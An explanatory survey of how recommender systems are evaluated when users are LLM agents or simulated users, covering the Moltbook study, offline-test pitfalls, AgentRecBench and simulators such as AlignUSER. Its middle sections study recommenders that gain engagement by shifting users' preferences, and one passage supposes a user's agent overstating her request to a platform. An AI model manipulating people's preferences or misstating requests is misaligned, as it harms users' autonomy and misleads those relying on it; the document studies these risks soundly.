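*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) studies recommendation on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network where only AI agents can post. Its data covers ten weeks from January to March 2026 and includes about 2.4 million posts by 175,000 agents. The study used the first nine weeks to predict which new forums each agent would post or comment in during the tenth. The table gives each method's hit rate at 10.

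| Method | Main evidence | Hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TopPopular | Overall activity in each forum | 4.4% |
| ItemKNN | Which forums tend to share the same agents | 4.5% |
| LightGCN | The network of links between agents and forums | 4.5% |
| SASRec | The order in which agents used forums | 4.6% |
| BPR-MF | A learned vector for each agent | 3.1% |
| UserKNN | Other agents with similar histories | 2.9% |
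| HybridMF | Learned vectors and the text of an agent's posts | 2.8% |
| ContentBased | The text of an agent's posts | 1.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structural evidence, which the top four methods use, predicts these agents' behaviour better than personal signals do. Recommending the most popular forums worked about as well as any other method. Agents' descriptions of themselves, such as "crypto-native entity", added nothing useful. Lack of data can't fully explain why the methods that modelled each agent did worse, because they still trailed among agents with at least 100 posts and comments.

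Structural and personal methods overlap, though. ItemKNN starts from the forums an agent has already used, and LightGCN learns a vector for every agent. ItemKNN also tended to place the first correct forum higher than TopPopular did, so an agent's history may carry some information after all.

The test also excluded every forum that an agent had already used. An agent that posted about cryptocurrency every day for ten weeks would have a very stable interest, but predicting that interest would not have counted. The active agents used only about 2.2 forums on average, so their preferences may show most when they return to a familiar forum.

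These results don't carry over directly to agents that act for people. Moltbook agents have owners, but the owners don't have to give them any preferences about content, and many of the agents keep little memory between sessions. An agent that chooses clips for Mara would have her requests and perhaps a record of her reactions. Its clicks could therefore be strong evidence of her preferences, though only as accurate as its understanding of her. Li and colleagues suggest that Moltbook agents may behave alike because they run on the same few language models, though the researchers couldn't see which models or settings the agents used. Agents acting for people could behave alike for the same reason.

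Li and colleagues' warning about unidentified agents in ordinary logs applies more widely. Suppose a personalised recommender has a hit rate of 30% for people and 3% for agents, while a popularity list has hit rates of 20% and 4%. If agents hold a fifth of the accounts in a test, the measured rates are 24.6% and 16.8%. The personalised system then leads by 7.8 points, compared with 10 points among people alone, and a service might underestimate how much personalisation helps its human users.

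Li and colleagues recommend detecting agent accounts and leaving them out of training and testing. This is harder when Mara and her agent share an account, because the service has to work out who made each click. It would be simpler for the agent to label its own clicks and send her request to the platform in words. But if the platform tends to give users less than they ask for, her agent has a reason to ask for 80% science when she wants 50%.

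## Recommendations that change preferences

The methods described so far assume that recommendations don't change what Mara wants. But months of game clips might give her a taste for games, so a reward model that was accurate in March could be wrong by May. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement can even get more engagement after such a change, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. If the catalogue is mostly games, for example, the recommender can satisfy Mara more easily once she loves games.

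### Learning, informing and shifting

Suppose Mara starts finishing more game clips. The service may have learned something about her, given her new information, or changed her tastes.

In a field experiment on a short-video platform, the recommender seems to have learned about tastes users already had rather than changed them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports on a "sleep reminder" campaign that was meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The researchers' explanation is that the campaign forced the recommender to try content it would not normally have tried, and that it went on showing more of this content because users liked it.

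Informing a user is different from changing her preferences. If the service shows Mara a game-design series she had never heard of, she may watch it every night without any change in what she likes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, think that changes in belief should generally not count as changes in preference. The same goes for satiation, as when someone who has just eaten breakfast turns down another. But current methods of learning rewards don't separate belief changes and satiation from changes in preference, so Mara's reward model would change even if her preferences didn't.

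Mara's tastes have shifted if she finds science clips slow after weeks of fast game clips, even though the science clips are as good as they were in March and she knows as much about them. A service could check for this by placing a few science clips at random in her feed every month. What the recommender has learned about her can't affect how she responds to a random clip, so a falling finish rate would suggest that she herself had changed.

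### A reward function that can move

The standard model of a program that plans ahead is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the user's cognitive state, which includes anything about her that affects how she rates what happens. The rule then covers both the world and the user:

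P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so an action that changes the user's θ can change how she scores later steps. Each step therefore has several possible scores, one for each θ she could reach. If no policy is best under all of these reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

Treating the user's preferences θ as part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on θ, doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It either leaves open which θ to use when scoring each step, or scores each step by the user's preferences at that moment, which is one of the answers in dispute.

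In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates the conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10. After the system shows him one, he becomes a believer and rates them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If each step is scored by his ratings at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing totals 30.

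Another example uses the same numbers with a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she favours them once she is energised. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If they are right, no formula that uses only the numbers can give the correct answer in both cases.

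### Which of Mara's preferences should count

Suppose the service is planning ten weeks of recommendations for Mara and, for simplicity, shows her one clip a week. She initially values a science clip at 1.0 and a game clip at 0.8. After four weeks of only game clips, she would value a science clip at 0.5 and a game clip at 1.5. Showing her only science clips would not change her preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Ten weeks of science | Ten weeks of games |
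|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 10 | 8 |
| Those she has after weeks of games | 5 | 15 |
| Those she has at the time | 10 | 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 1.5 = 12.2 |
| Those she ends up with on that feed | 10 | 15 |

Recommending science was the better policy according to her initial preferences, but recommending games was better according to her later ones. Even if the service had exact values for all these numbers, they would not determine what it should show her.

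Using the preferences Mara has at the time rewards the service for changing her, though it may seem the obvious way to respect her. Four weeks of slightly lower scores lead to six weeks of much higher ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise total engagement already use preferences in roughly this way, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. They prove a general version of the problem for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. In these cases, if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the user. For Mara, six weeks is far enough, because science has the higher total score over five weeks (5 to 4.7) but games have the higher total over six (6.2 to 6).

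Shorter plans don't reliably prevent harmful influence, though. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces users' trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will keep choosing it.

The argument for using her final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. A survey that asked Mara after ten weeks whether the feed had been worth her time would apply this standard. But her earlier objections would then not count, which further strengthens the incentive to influence her. Games would already score higher over five weeks, by 7.5 to 5, and in Bob's case a single step would be enough.

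Mara's initial preferences favour science. If she takes up game design in the summer, a service that follows this standard would keep choosing science because she wanted it in March. "Initial" also depends on when the service first measured her preferences. If it had first measured them after the four weeks of games, it would protect the preferences those weeks produced.

Judging an AI assistant by a user's initial preferences can even lead it to push the user away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should talk him into becoming a poet and staying one, however unhappy he becomes.

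Mara may also have a preference about the change itself, such as not wanting to become someone who finds science dull. The model can represent this only indirectly, because its reward functions score steps in the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Adding such preferences would be useful, but they can change too. After weeks of games, Mara may be glad her taste changed. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift and manipulation. They don't think preferences about preferences can settle this on their own, as with choices made under addiction.

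A more cautious standard allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could reach. Suppose that doing nothing means recommending an even mix of science and games, which is worth 9 over ten weeks by Mara's initial preferences and 10 by her later ones. Adding science lowers the score by her later preferences, and adding games lowers it by her initial ones, so the even mix is the only mix of the two that is allowed. The service could still improve on it by recommending something that scores higher by both sets of preferences, such as a documentary about game design that she would value at 1.1 before the change and 1.6 after it.

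Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards. Each either could reward influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that it often ruled out everything except doing nothing.

### Penalising induced shifts

One of the eight standards uses the preferences that the user would have developed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already proposed a way to estimate them. Their baseline is how a user's preferences would change if a recommender showed her items at random. They call these changes "natural preference shifts" and treat the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender. The method works as follows:

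1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's preferences at each step, and a version of the logistic choice model turns them into predicted choices.
2. Run the model forward to simulate how users would change under a proposed recommender and under a random one.
3. Score every item chosen under the proposed recommender three times: by the user's preferences at that point, by her initial preferences, and by those she would have had with the random recommender. The sum becomes the objective for training.

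If a random feed would leave Mara's preferences unchanged, ten weeks of science score 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and ten weeks of games score 12.2 + 8 + 8 = 28.2. If she would instead value science at 0.9 and games at 1.0 throughout a random feed, science scores 29 and games 30.2. The choice of baseline can therefore change which option scores higher. A random feed isn't a neutral baseline, because on a service where nine clips in ten are about games, it would consist mostly of games.

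Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. They represented preferences and content as directions on a circle, and users engaged more when the two were closer together. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected future feeds to satisfy. They also chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving their preferences there.

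| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users into one region, where their choices had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalised version had the best total because it was trained to maximise that total. The roughly 30% drop in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it a slight expense, but a company might not consider it slight.

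These figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which a real service can't see. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on the learned user model, the model's estimate was 15.15 for the penalised recommender, close to the true total of 15.52, but 7.17 for the unpenalised one, whose true total was only 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated how harmful the unpenalised one was. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways.

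### Evidence from real users

There is little evidence on how much real recommenders change what people want. One of the best recent experiments is about political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

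The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes this asymmetry to accounts that people started following because of the algorithm and kept following after it was turned off. A user who switches to a chronological feed doesn't return to the feed she would have had without the algorithm, which makes it hard to measure preferences that the algorithm hasn't shifted. The experiment had no effect on which party people said they supported. It also measured opinions rather than tastes, and some participants may have changed their minds because of what they read, which is closer to being informed (or misinformed) than to having their preferences changed.

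Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that slanted recommendations had little effect on polarization in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

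Netflix ran a much larger experiment to measure how recommendations divert viewing from some titles to others. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes eight groups of about a million users each, who for five weeks saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. People may watch more of a category while it is prominent without coming to like it more. A follow-up could put every group back on the same kind of feed and check whether the differences in viewing last.

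Experiments like these are hard to extend. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that studies of real users are limited by short observation periods and platform restrictions. In the mathematical model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who uses the system less can drift back towards her original opinion, so a study that measured her too late could miss a real shift.

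### Profiles that feed back

In a multi-agent recommender, a profiling agent's summary of a user can change what she sees next, and her response then goes into the next summary. *KVUse* (2026) prompts an LLM to write a new profile of 150 to 300 words that accounts for the user's current profile and her latest activity. The prompt also instructs the model not to mention the update, the previous profile or the passage of time. An agent that reads only the new profile can't distinguish a taste the user has had for years from one she acquired last month.

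Such a loop can drift even if her tastes stay the same. Suppose the profiler records what share of the clips she finished were games, and the ranker fills the same share of the next feed with games. She always finishes 70% of game clips and 50% of science clips, so each rewrite of the profile multiplies the ratio of games to science by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4.

| Rewrites of the profile | Games in the feed |
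|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 5 | 84% |

A feed that started as an even mix would be almost three-quarters games, like Mara's actual feed, after three rewrites of her profile. Neither agent makes an obvious mistake, since the profiler accurately reports what she finished and the ranker follows the profile. If the profiler compared finish rates instead of counts, games would stay at 58% of the feed. But if watching games also makes her like them more, her finish rates will change too, and correcting for exposure won't be enough.

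A related problem is that agents that reflect on their errors can overlook the feed's effect on a user's taste. Like AgentCF, *STARec* (2025) revises a written profile when its predictions turn out wrong. The revision request contains the current profile, the item, the prediction and the feedback, but not what the service has been showing the user. If the feed has changed Mara's taste, the agent will treat the change as its own earlier mistake. *Seeing and Reflecting* (2026) also warns that adding past interactions to an agent's memory can amplify false signals and make its picture of the user drift. A service could keep dated copies of each profile, along with the mix of clips the user had been shown, and have a checker look for large profile changes that follow changes in exposure.

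Simulated users with fixed personas can't show whether a recommender changes preferences. A simulated Mara who always values science at 1.0 and games at 0.8 will give the same ratings after ten weeks of games, so a recommender that would change the real Mara's preferences looks harmless. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) therefore gives each simulated user a base profile drawn from a real user's history and a second profile that can change during the simulation.

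*SimUSER* (2025) tested 50 simulated users on a recommender that offered only action and horror films. The users' ratings of these overrepresented genres tended to rise, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations, while very different genres generally got lower ratings. This resembles the effect of repeated exposure on people, but the paper says it needs more validation. How fast the ratings change depends on the language model and its memory, so a service can't use the experiment to predict how quickly Mara's own tastes would change.

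## Tests on recorded behaviour

Finding out whether a feed has changed someone's tastes can take months, so researchers usually test recommenders on old logs. They hide each user's last interaction and check how high the system ranks it. The test needs few resources, and anyone with the same data can repeat it. But a system scores well by predicting what users do. If that differs from what they value, a system that infers their values more accurately may score worse.

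### Three rankings for Mara

Suppose the hidden item is one of the 52 clips Mara finished, and the system ranks ten candidates, five about games and five about science. One ranking follows her clicks, another follows her Sunday answer, and a third is a compromise between the two. None of the three distinguishes between clips on the same topic.

| Ranking | Top five | Hit rate at 5 |
|---|---|---|
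| Follows her clicks | 5 games | 81% |
| Compromise | 3 games, 2 science | 56% |
| Follows her statement | 5 science | 19% |

If Mara meant what she said, the ranking that suits her best scores lowest, well below the 50% that a random order would get. If she asked for science only because it sounded good, the ranking that follows her clicks may suit her better. The scores are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which ranking reflects her values.

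A low hit rate isn't a good sign either, since a feed in a language Mara doesn't speak would have one too. A system that learned both her habits and her values could predict that she will finish a game clip and that she would rather not have seen it. The test would reward only the first prediction. Hit rates are more informative within a topic. If two systems both offer Mara science clips, the one that gives higher ranks to the clips she finished probably knows more about which science she likes.

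Some hits require no knowledge of the user. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) examines "one-hop memorization", in which a model learns that one item often directly follows another and recommends the second to anyone who has the first. According to *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026), much of the performance gain from LLMs in that study came from cases where the hidden item was a direct successor of this kind. Predicting that someone who buys a tennis racket will buy balls next requires no information about why she plays.

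### Items the service never showed

Researchers often fill the candidate list with random items the user has never interacted with, and count them as wrong answers. For Mara, one of these might be the volcano series that the service never showed her. A recommender that ranked it above the hidden clip would lose points, even if she would have loved it. If she would prefer 5% of unseen clips to the hidden one, a list with 19 unseen clips has a 62% chance of containing at least one she would prefer.

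The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang suggests that services do overlook such items, but it didn't measure how much this distorts test scores.

One fix is to record which items were displayed and use only those as wrong answers, as RecRM-Bench does, although users may not have noticed them all. A better fix is to put a few random clips in people's feeds and test only on those, because the old recommender did not choose them. The drawback is that users get some poor recommendations.

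### Data from the future

When a test hides each user's last interaction, the training data can include events that happened after it, because users' histories end at different times. Suppose the last clip Mara watched, in March, is about a little-known game that becomes a hit in April. If the training data includes other people's viewing from April, the model will rate the clip highly, although nobody could have known in March that the game would be popular.

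*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) reports how 85 papers split their data. About 28% held out each user's last interaction for testing, and 53.7% split the data at random. Both methods can leak later data into training. Only 12.3% split the data at a single point in time. These figures don't measure how much the leakage inflated the scores.

*Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) explains that splitting the data at one date removes the leak, because the model trains on everything before that date and predicts what comes after. The test then leaves out users who were active on only one side of the date, unless it treats newcomers separately.

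### Small samples of candidates

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user is slow, so many researchers rank the hidden item against a small random sample. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2021) shows that this can change which recommender scores best. In the paper's example, three recommenders each rank a hidden item within a catalogue of 10,000 in five test cases. The last two columns apply the paper's simplest correction to the same ranks.

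| Recommender | True ranks | Hit rate at 10, full catalogue | 99 sampled items | 99, corrected | 999, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 every time | 0% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| B | 40, 40, 4,482, 8,437, 9,266 | 0% | 40% | 27% | 1% |
| C | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 | 20% | 57% | 22% | 18% |

Recommender A never ranks the hidden item in the top ten, yet it scores perfectly on the sampled test. An item in 100th place has 99 of the other 9,999 items above it. A random sample of 99 of the other items includes about one of those higher-ranked items on average, so the hidden item usually comes near the top of the sample.

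The correction scales the sampled rank up to the size of the catalogue:

estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / m

Here n is the number of items in the catalogue and m is the number sampled. With 99 sampled items, an item ranked second in the sample moves to 1 + 9,999 × 1 / 99 = 102nd, which no longer counts as a hit. An item ranked first stays first, and A's item comes first in 37% of samples, so the corrected test still wrongly puts A ahead. It gets the order right only with the larger sample.

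In an experiment with real recommenders on MovieLens, sampled scores made the worst one look like the best, and repeating the test with new samples would not have helped. Corrected scores gave the true order more often. Krichene and Rendle advise researchers to avoid sampling where they can. That is difficult with an LLM agent, which would have to read thousands of descriptions. Instead, a retriever that needs little compute could search the whole catalogue and pass its top 100 items to the agent, and researchers would record a miss whenever the hidden item isn't among them.

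### Test data that the model has already read

Splitting the data by date doesn't help if a language model saw the whole dataset in pretraining. MovieLens and Amazon's reviews are public, and researchers often use them to test recommenders that use LLMs.

The evidence on how much recommendation data language models memorise is mixed. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites MovieLens-1M memorisation rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for LLaMA-3.1 405B. But *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports almost no recall in three other models, which were shown all but a user's last interaction and asked for the missing one. The best model was right for about 0.22% of MovieLens users, and none recalled a measurable share of the book or beauty data.

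The studies tested different models and may also have measured different kinds of memory. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) reports some success in extracting item text from LLaMA models, but none in extracting numerical data on users and ratings. Memorizing which films are in MovieLens gives a model a small advantage, but a model that has memorized what a particular user watched last already has the answer.

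A model could also benefit from its training data without recalling any particular user. If it was trained on many reviews by people who bought a stand with their keyboard, it may predict that the next keyboard buyer wants a stand. The same pattern would help it make predictions for real customers, but not about products released after its training.

The safest way to avoid testing on memorised data is to use interactions from after the model's training data ends, or logs that nobody has published. If that isn't possible, researchers can first ask the model to name each user's last interaction without offering any candidates, and leave out users for whom it answers correctly. This would also remove some users whose last interaction the model guessed without having memorised it.

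### AgentRecBench

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRecBench*, combined data from Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp into an environment that an agent can search for users, items and reviews. Filters control what it can see. The benchmark has three groups of tasks:

- In the classic task, the agent can use the user's full profile and history.
- In the evolving-interest tasks, it works with a window of either three months or one week.
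- In the cold-start tasks, either the user or the item has few recorded interactions.

Each test has 20 candidates, one from the user's history and 19 with no recorded interaction. The score is the average of the hit rates at 1, 3 and 5. A random order would get hit rates of 5%, 15% and 25%, so the chance score is 15%.

Shang and colleagues compared two conventional recommenders with eight agents. Four agents were simple designs, with or without memory and step-by-step reasoning, one was Agent4Rec, and three were the top entries in an open competition with 295 teams. The table gives some of the results with Qwen-72B as the agents' language model.

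| Method | Amazon, classic | Goodreads, classic | Yelp, classic | Amazon, one week | Goodreads, one week | Yelp, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN (conventional) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 59.1 | 22.3 | 68.9 |
| BaseAgent (a direct prompt) | 39.0 | 15.7 | 3.7 | 13.3 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| Agent4Rec | 23.3 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 | 9.0 |
| Baseline666 (competition winner) | 69.0 | 45.0 | 7.0 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 0.0 |

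Shang and colleagues' comparison supports their conclusion that agents are superior less strongly than it appears to. On the classic task, the data was too sparse for the conventional recommenders to learn anything, so they scored exactly 15.0, which is chance level. LightGCN did learn on the one-week task and beat Baseline666 on Amazon and Yelp, though Baseline666 reached 71.3 on Amazon with DeepSeek-V3 as its language model.

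On the classic task with Yelp data, every agent did worse than chance, whichever language model it used. Either the agents consistently ranked the hidden business low, or many of their answers were invalid. Two agents with memory scored exactly 0 on all three datasets when they ran on GPT-4o-mini, which looks like a technical failure.

Baseline666 won mainly by choosing different item details for each platform, such as similar books for Goodreads. Its prompt contains the user's past reviews and ratings, details of the 20 candidates, and an instruction to rank the candidates without analysis. This is good evidence that the choice of input matters, but little evidence about whether several agents can infer values. Shang and colleagues say the benchmark covers single-agent systems so far, and plan to add multi-agent ones.

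The data includes users' reviews and star ratings, but the benchmark uses them only as information for the agents. Shang and colleagues mention no minimum rating for the hidden item, so a novel that a reader gave one star could be the right answer. They could hide only items that the user gave four or five stars, or have agents predict which of two books a reader rated higher. Either change would bring the test closer to measuring what users think of an item after trying it.

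### Who decides the right answer

Other benchmarks score more than the position of one item. *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (2025) introduces RecBench+, which tests LLM assistants on five types of request. Zeng and colleagues compare RecBench+ with their own benchmark and five others. All seven score behaviour prediction, four score item ranking, and only RecRM-Bench fully covers instructions, facts, relevance, ranking and behaviour. Their comparison has no category for the user's own judgement of the recommendations.

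| Test | What counts as right | Does the user judge the recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRecBench | An item from the user's history | No |
| RecRM-Bench | Clicks and orders, plus labels from people and LLMs | No |
| Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's pilot | The user's next purchase | No |
| ZOOM's test of values | Values chosen by annotators | No |

Live tests avoid leaks from the future and small candidate samples, but they can still fail to show whether people were glad they watched. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that adjusts a working video recommender every three days, for example by changing how many candidates each source may supply. Experiments on real users measured how these changes affected watch time and the number of viewing sessions.

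### Testing the steps in between

The final list can be good even when the profile is wrong. Suppose Mara's profiler wrongly writes "dislikes science", but the ranker mostly ignores the profile and puts popular clips first. If the clip held out for the test is a popular game clip, the system scores a hit. The error appears only when another agent uses the profile, perhaps to choose science channels for her to follow. Two errors can also cancel out, as when the retriever has mislabelled some science clips as games.

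Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo therefore propose testing the intermediate steps too:

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Memory | Precision and recall against the user's true state, the share of retrieved facts that are out of date, and the share of deletion requests that the system honours |
| Evidence | The share of agents' claims that retrieved evidence supports |
| Cost | Time, tokens and money, compared with the quality of the ranking |
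| Attribution | Whether an error in the final list can be traced to one agent or message |

False lines in Mara's profile lower its precision, and missing relevant facts lower its recall. A line about a chemistry exam she has already taken would count as out of date and would keep affecting her feed until an agent removed it.

To find which agent caused an error, a developer could replace one agent's output with a correct version and run the rest again. If a corrected profile fixes Mara's list, the profiler was at fault. If the list doesn't change, the ranker may not be using the profile. This test requires a record of every message, and sometimes the developer has to correct two agents' outputs together before the list improves.

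Testing only the final list can miss many errors. If each of four agents independently makes a mistake in 5% of requests, at least one agent makes a mistake in 18.5% of requests. If only 10% of the final lists are bad, at least 8.5% of requests contain a mistake that doesn't show in the list.

The pilot by Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo tested how much individual agents improve recommendations. Each pipeline ranked ten candidate items, one of which was the user's next purchase. Adding a profiler raised NDCG@10 from 0.632 to 0.637 for users with diverse histories, but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.716 for typical users. Adding a critic lowered it to 0.692 for typical users, at nearly four times the cost. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo suggest that the critic introduced errors because it had no outside evidence to check the ranking against. The pilot did not score the profiles themselves, so a profile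 could have helped the ranking while misdescribing the user.

Scoring a profile's accuracy requires knowing the user's true state. A developer can use the log to confirm that Mara finishes most game clips, but not that she values excitement. Checking the profile's claim about excitement against her clicks would score the profile on how well it matches her behaviour, as the hidden-item test does.

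## Tests with simulated users and with people

An old log can't show how Mara would respond to a feed she never saw. To find out, developers can try the feed on people or on simulated users. Simulated users are much cheaper, but they are useful for testing values only if they resemble people in the ways that matter.

### Persona, memory and actions

A simulated user usually has a persona, a memory and a list of possible actions. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes RecAgent, an early simulated user built on an LLM. Its persona includes an age, a job, personality traits and interests. The agent can search, browse, click, turn the page, chat with another agent or post to its friends.

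RecAgent's memory imitates human memory. An LLM compresses each event into a short sentence and gives it an importance score. The sentence enters short-term memory, and if the agent meets enough similar events, the program moves it to long-term memory along with a summary. Long-term memories can fade, with a chance of forgetting proportional to:

g = 1 − (s + r)/2 × max(r^β, δ)

Here s is the memory's importance and r is its recency, both between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how fast memories fade, and δ gives important old memories a chance of surviving. With β = 2 and δ = 0.2, a striking clip from yesterday (s = 0.8, r = 0.9) has a g of 0.31. Much later, when r has dropped to 0.1, its g is 0.91.

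Wang and colleagues tested RecAgent on 20 MovieLens users by mixing each user's last few films with others and asking the simulator's agents to pick them out. The agents did 68% better than the best older simulator and 8% worse than people given the same task. Those people were presumably guessing a stranger's choices, so the test doesn't show how closely the agents match the users themselves. In a separate test, annotators found the agents' chats and posts less believable after 15 rounds, which is a concern for simulations of long-term use.

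Agent4Rec, the simulator in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), takes its personas from real logs. An LLM summarises each user's tastes from 25 randomly chosen items in their history. Each persona also includes three traits: how many items the user rates, how far their ratings are from the average, and how many genres they cover. The agent's memory also records satisfaction and fatigue. The agent sees four films per page, watches and rates some of them, and decides whether to continue, up to five pages.

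The agents' average satisfaction was 2.93 out of 10 with random recommendations, 3.42 with popular films and 3.85 with LightGCN, which is a plausible order. But the agents rarely gave a film one or two stars. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the LLM already has information about which films are bad, so the agents avoid them, whereas people often find out by watching.

### Why Agent4Rec's score falls

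Zhang and colleagues also gave each of 1,000 agents 20 items and asked which ones the real user had interacted with. On MovieLens, the agents' F1 score was 0.70 when the user had interacted with 10 of the 20 items, but 0.32 when the user had interacted with only two. Precision fell from 0.69 to 0.21, while recall rose from 0.75 to 0.78.

The agents were almost as good at telling items apart in the second test as in the first. The reported accuracy and recall imply that they accepted 36% of the wrong items in the first test and 40% in the second. A simpler explanation for the difference in results is that the second list had 18 wrong items instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues blame hallucination, because the agents tend to pick a similar number of items from any list. The second test is more realistic, because most of a real catalogue doesn't suit any given user.

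### Training a simulated user to match people

Instead of relying on prompts, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *AlignUSER*, train a small LLM on records of what people did:

1. The model learns to predict the page that follows each action, such as the product page that opens after a click.
2. For each recorded human choice, the system samples three other actions that the model finds plausible and obtains the page that each would lead to.
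3. The LLM explains why the person's choice was better and why it fits her persona.
4. The model learns to produce the explanation followed by the person's choice.

A second version, AlignUSER+, adds a graph of the user's preferences and has the agent question its first choice before acting. The table compares both versions on MovieLens with earlier simulators and a rule that accepts every item.

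| Simulated user | F1, 10 of 20 items correct | F1, 2 of 20 correct | Accuracy, 2 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecAgent | 0.62 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Agent4Rec | 0.70 | 0.32 | 62% |
| SimUSER | 0.78 | 0.50 | 68% |
| AlignUSER | 0.82 | 0.57 | 71% |
| AlignUSER+ | 0.83 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Accept everything | 0.67 | 0.18 | 10% |

AlignUSER is clearly better than the earlier simulators, although a simulator that rejected every item in the harder test would be 90% accurate. On the easier test, Agent4Rec is barely more accurate than accepting every item, and RecAgent does worse. As in tests on old logs, accepting an item that the user would love but never came across counts as an error.

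Bougie and colleagues swap Agent4Rec's precision and recall, which makes recall appear to collapse. Their labels can't be right, because an agent with a recall of 0.21 and a precision of 0.78 would be about 92% accurate on the harder test, not 62%. The swap doesn't change the F1 scores.

In a comparison of simulators with real online shoppers, AlignUSER predicted a shopper's exact next action 51% of the time, versus 24% for SimUSER and 23% for Agent4Rec. It visited 5.1 pages per session, close to the shoppers' 5.3, and its purchase rate was within 2.5 percentage points of theirs.

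In the closest thing to a live test, Bougie and colleagues simulated the competing recommenders from 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform and compared the results with the recorded outcomes. Of the simulators, AlignUSER+ had the highest rank correlation with the real outcomes. The outcome measured was the number of pages visited, so even a perfect correlation would show only that a simulator predicts engagement.

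### What simulation is good for

Tests with simulated users are cheap and repeatable. Bougie and colleagues estimate that 1,000 interactions with AlignUSER take about 0.6 hours and cost $6 to $8, not counting training. A developer can reset a simulated Mara and show her ten different feeds, while the real Mara would remember the first. A bad feed also harms no one if only a program sees it.

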